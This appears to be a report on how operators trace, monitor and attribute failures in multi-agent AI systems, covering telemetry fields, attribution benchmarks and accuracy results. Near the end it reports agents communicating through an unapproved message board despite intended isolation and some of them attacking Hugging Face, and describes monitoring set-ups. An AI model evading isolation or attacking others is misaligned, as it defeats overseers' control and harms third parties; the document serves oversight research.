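| Type of operation | always | invoke_agent |
| Provider of the model | always | anthropic |
| Agent's name, ID and version | when available | Payments agent, 1.0.0 |
| Conversation ID | when available | conv_81 |
| Length of the input and the reply | recommended | 1,900 and 240 tokens |
| Messages the agent received | only if the operator opts in | "The lamp arrived broken…" |

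(A token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word.)

Without the last field, the span shows that the lead agent called the Payments agent and how much text passed between them, but not what the lead agent asked for. An operator may have good reason not to record messages, which take up more storage and can contain customers' private details.

Even the recorded provider name can be wrong. Many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the recording software may write "openai" when another company's model answered. The conventions also change quickly. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI fields in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the provider field. OpenTelemetry tells existing software to keep the old format unless the operator chooses the new one, so two agents at the same company may record the same fact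 under different field names.

### How agents' calls differ from ordinary calls

The lead agent's code contains only a call to a model. As in Drexler's scheme for matching tasks to services, it doesn't name the service the agent will call. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the model then either writes a response or requests a tool call, depending on the prompt. Static analysis might recover the list of tools the agent may use, but it can't predict which one the model will pick for a particular customer.

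The request is also written in prose, such as "refund this customer in full". An inspector has to work out whether the sender meant "in full" to include postage, and whether the Payments agent interpreted it the same way.

Finally, the same input can lead to different calls. OpenTelemetry has a field for the random seed that some models accept, but its definition says only that requests with the same seed are more likely to return the same result. Suppose the lead agent consults Accounts on 5% of identical refund requests. A tester who sends the request 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing that call, and needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. In an ordinary service, the tester could usually find the condition that triggers a rare call by reading the code, but here there may be no such condition.

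A trace works best when one agent gives another a job and waits for the answer, because each span has a single parent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents also cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. Peers are harder to trace. If two agents leave notes for each other in a shared file, a trace may record every read and write without linking the agents, as happens when ordinary services share a database.

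### The first tests, in 2025

Researchers check whether a record is enough to explain a failure by giving the record to a language model and asking which agent went wrong and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first widely used test, Who&When.

They call a step in a failed run decisive if the run would have succeeded with a correct action at that step and later steps that followed from it. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts as the cause.

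The test has 184 failures from 127 systems. Software generated 126 of the systems, each for a single question. The other was Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of five agents designed by people. Three experts read the logs and marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers.

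The researchers then tried three ways of giving a log to a model. The model could read everything at once, read one step at a time until it noticed a mistake, or repeatedly choose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. The best method for finding the agent that made the mistake was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the step was right only 14.2% of the time. In logs of more than 90 steps, all three almost never found the step. Their combined answers were more useful. When the researchers added up the answers for Magentic-One's failures, every method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A developer could use those totals to decide which agent to improve, but they wouldn't explain what happened to a particular customer.

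*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can give a fuller diagnosis. It contains 148 long traces in which people marked errors using a detailed list of error types. The best model at the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, also from that year, classified failures instead of scoring models on finding them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, a 2026 review, reports that the project sorted more than 1,600 traces into 14 kinds of failure, and that poor coordination and poor system design did as much harm as mistakes by individual models. A breakdown in coordination may have no single agent or step at fault, which is a problem for tests like Who&When. The review also notes that a traditional program may stop with an error message at the point of failure, while an agent can continue and produce a wrong answer many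 steps later.

### A wrong price in a travel plan

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, give an example of such a silent failure. A team of agents was planning a trip that included a two-night stay:

1. At steps 73 to 77, the agent responsible for lodging recorded several places to stay. It entered each nightly price as the total for both nights, so a room at $100 a night (an invented figure) would go into the plan as $100 instead of $200.
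2. The system later chose the place recorded at step 74.
3. Further steps checked the plan repeatedly. One of them corrected an arithmetic error in the budget for food and activities but left the lodging total alone.
4. The final itinerary still contained the wrong total, and the task failed.

The record of this run is complete, and a person could read all of it. Adding up the budget again wouldn't expose the mistake, because the arithmetic is correct and only the price is wrong. The reader has to notice that the original price was per night, then trace it through dozens of later steps in which every agent treated it as settled. A dependency graph wouldn't show the mistake either, since the right agents called one another in a sensible order.

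The official answer is step 73, where the misreading began, even though the chosen room came from step 74. A program that answered 74 would get no credit for the exact step, but its answer would still lead an engineer directly to the mistake. Scores for the exact step therefore somewhat understate the usefulness of a program's answers.

### Which step deserves the blame?

The tests don't all define blame the same way. Suppose one agent makes up a fact, and two steps later another agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. LongRCA Bench assigns blame to the first agent. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns it to the checker, because the run could still have succeeded until the checker let the fact through. Both choices are reasonable, but the same answer would be right in one test and wrong in the other.

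People also disagree when they use the same definition. For LongRCA Bench, 22 graduate students in computer science marked failures independently. Two students who looked at the same failure chose the same step 40% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38% of the time. Experts then settled the disagreements and removed cases that remained ambiguous, so the final answers should be more reliable than any one student's. Still, a program that scored 40% would match the official answers about as often as the students matched each other.

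Re-running the system could settle some of these disputes. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues in its title that attributing a failure requires making the correction and running the system again. One run may not be enough, because agents behave differently each time. For example, if a system restarted from step 73 with nothing corrected would succeed in 30% of attempts, a single success after a correction would be weak evidence that the correction mattered. The engineer would need to compare many runs with the correction and many without it.

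### What a fuller record adds

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it had read. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the cases, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause from such a log. They built a test called TraceElephant, with 220 failures from three systems. Its records include the exact input to each agent, the results from its tools, and a description of the whole system. Removing parts of the record had these effects on a program that could search through it:

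| Record | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Without the description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The inputs helped most in finding the step. If an agent didn't use a customer's address, only its input shows whether it received the address. OpenTelemetry records these inputs only if the operator opts in, so the default settings leave out much of what an investigator would need.

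Letting the program re-run the system from suspect steps raised its accuracy for steps from 30.3% to 33.3%. In both cases, the program had the correct answer to the original task, which an operator investigating a real failure may not have. Without that answer, re-running raised accuracy from 26.1% to 27.6%.

Early mistakes were the hardest to find. In failed Magentic-One runs, the program found the right step for 52% of mistakes in the last third of the run, but only 8% of those in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan at the start may do no visible harm until much later, after the agents have changed course several times.

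### Accuracy in late 2026

Newer models do much better on the original test. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave Who&When's logs to several models in October 2026. The table compares their best results with the best that GPT-4o achieved in 2025 using any of the three reading methods:

| Who&When logs | Random guess | GPT-4o, 2025 | Best model, October 2026 |
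|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 steps: right agent | 29% | 54% | 67% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Up to 10 steps: right step | 19% | 26% | 52% (GPT-5.6 Terra) |
| Up to 130 steps: right agent | 12% | 55% | 82% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Up to 130 steps: right step | 4% | 9% | 39% (Claude Opus 4.8) |

The best models tested found the right step about half the time in short logs and about 40% of the time in longer ones. The exact ranking means little, because the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 63 short logs and 28 long ones. If so, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 on long logs by just one log. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may score higher.

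Cheaper models do much worse. *ReCast* (2026) tested three of them, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on Who&When and TraceElephant. Reading one step at a time, the models found the right step in 11% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the set of logs.

Mistakes are still hard to locate in long records. LongRCA Bench has 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps, and half of the mistakes occurred at least 48 steps before the end. Using the inexpensive model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, five existing methods found the step with the mistake in 3% to 13% of these failures, compared with 30% to 36% on Who&When. The two datasets also contain different tasks, so length may not explain the whole gap.

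The researchers' own method identified the right step in 24% of cases, or 37% if an answer within five steps counts. It first summarises the log in segments to find suspicious steps, then retrieves the original text of those steps and of the instructions that led to them. The model can then judge whether an agent made a mistake or followed a mistaken instruction, though it has to do so without the instructions if the system didn't log them. The method named the right agent in 51% of cases, but always naming the agent most often at fault in each group of tasks would have scored 40%.

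Zheng and colleagues think that some models contain more information about the failure than their answers show. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the numbers that small open models compute internally as they read the logs. With Alibaba's Qwen 7B, the probe found the right step in 48% of short logs, while the model's own answers were right in 14% at best. This suggests that better methods could get more accurate answers from existing models. But the probe was trained on logs with the answers marked, so it may partly have learned where mistakes usually occur in this collection, which would help less with a new system.

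### What the operating system can add

All of these tests assume that the log accurately records what the agents did. An agent's own log typically contains its messages, its tool calls and their results. If the agent runs a script, the log may contain one command and a line reporting success, even though the script opened hundreds of files, started other programs and contacted a server.

*AgentSight* (2025) describes a tool that records this activity from outside the agent. Like Netflix's network monitoring, it uses eBPF, so developers don't have to add anything to the agent. It records network traffic and events in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and tries to link them to the messages between the agent and its model. An investigator could see both the model's request to run the script and what the machine did as a result.

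Each kind of record fills gaps in the other. The operating system's events can show that a program read a customer file the messages don't mention, and the messages may explain why it was read. AgentSight's weak point is that it has to infer which message led to which event. That should be easy when one agent runs one command at a time, but when many agents share a machine, it becomes the same matching problem that made TraceWeaver less accurate in heavy traffic. Like other ways of recording calls, AgentSight covers only the company's own machines.

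### Listing the agents and their tools

A list of tools compiled from past traces contains only the tools that agents have used. The tools they could have used are recorded in a separate field, which is optional in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, but OpenTelemetry added conventions for it only in release 1.39, according to Greptime's history. Agents that run without tracing don't appear in the traces at all, like services without instrumentation.

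A complete list of an agent's tools may still show very little about what the agent can do. Monzo's rule files were informative because each one permitted a call to one particular service. A shell, a tool for typing commands to the operating system, is also a single entry on a list, but an agent can use it to run almost any program on the machine. In that case, it is more useful to know what the machine permits, such as which network addresses are reachable from it.

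Agents may also have connections that their operator never intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated through an unapproved message board, although the company had meant to keep them isolated from one another. A list of intended connections would have shown no link between these agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that people may be unable to monitor a group of agents even if they can monitor each member.

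METR, which evaluates AI models, also gives a rare indication of what an outside inspection costs. To investigate an attack by some of these agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and used about $400,000 in AI credits. The transcripts they first received were incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set for their last visit.

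The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At 30 seconds each, one person would need over 580 hours to read them, about four times the hours three people can work in six eight-hour days. The investigators reached detailed conclusions from these records, but only with OpenAI's cooperation and a great deal of help from AI.

### Following a thousand agents

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes two Anthropic projects to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check. In the first, one researcher directed dozens of agents for 11 days. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively.

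A platform called Prove2Me coordinated its agents through a shared graph. When an agent split a mathematical statement into smaller ones, the graph linked the statement to its parts, and other agents could look up which unproved parts were ready to work on. Operators of microservices usually have to recover their dependency graph after the fact, whereas these agents built theirs as they worked and used it to choose their next task. An unrecorded split would have hidden work from the other agents, so the team had a practical reason to keep the graph current. The graph showed how the statements fitted together, but not which agent had influenced which.

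In the second project, one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them, though they had some help, including 47 results proved in the first project. They used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. As with the shop's agents and their shared file, a trace of this team would contain many database queries and few direct calls between agents. To find out why a helper chose an approach, an investigator would have to work out which notes it had read.

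Anthropic ran each agent in the team on its own virtual machine without internet access, and required everything the agent sent to the model, the database or the shared code to pass through one gateway. An operator who records traffic at such a gateway can tell what the agents sent without relying on their own logs.

The first project produced about 6 billion tokens of output, and the second produced about 2 billion, or roughly 1.5 billion words. Reading all of the second project's output at 250 words a minute would take one person 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work.

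Software checked every step of the finished proof, so nobody had to read it to trust the result. The travel agents had no comparable way to catch a nightly price in the wrong place. A correct proof doesn't show whether an agent did something harmful while producing it, so Anthropic checked the agents' conduct separately. One program examined every command and file edit before it ran, and another reviewed all the team's actions afterwards.
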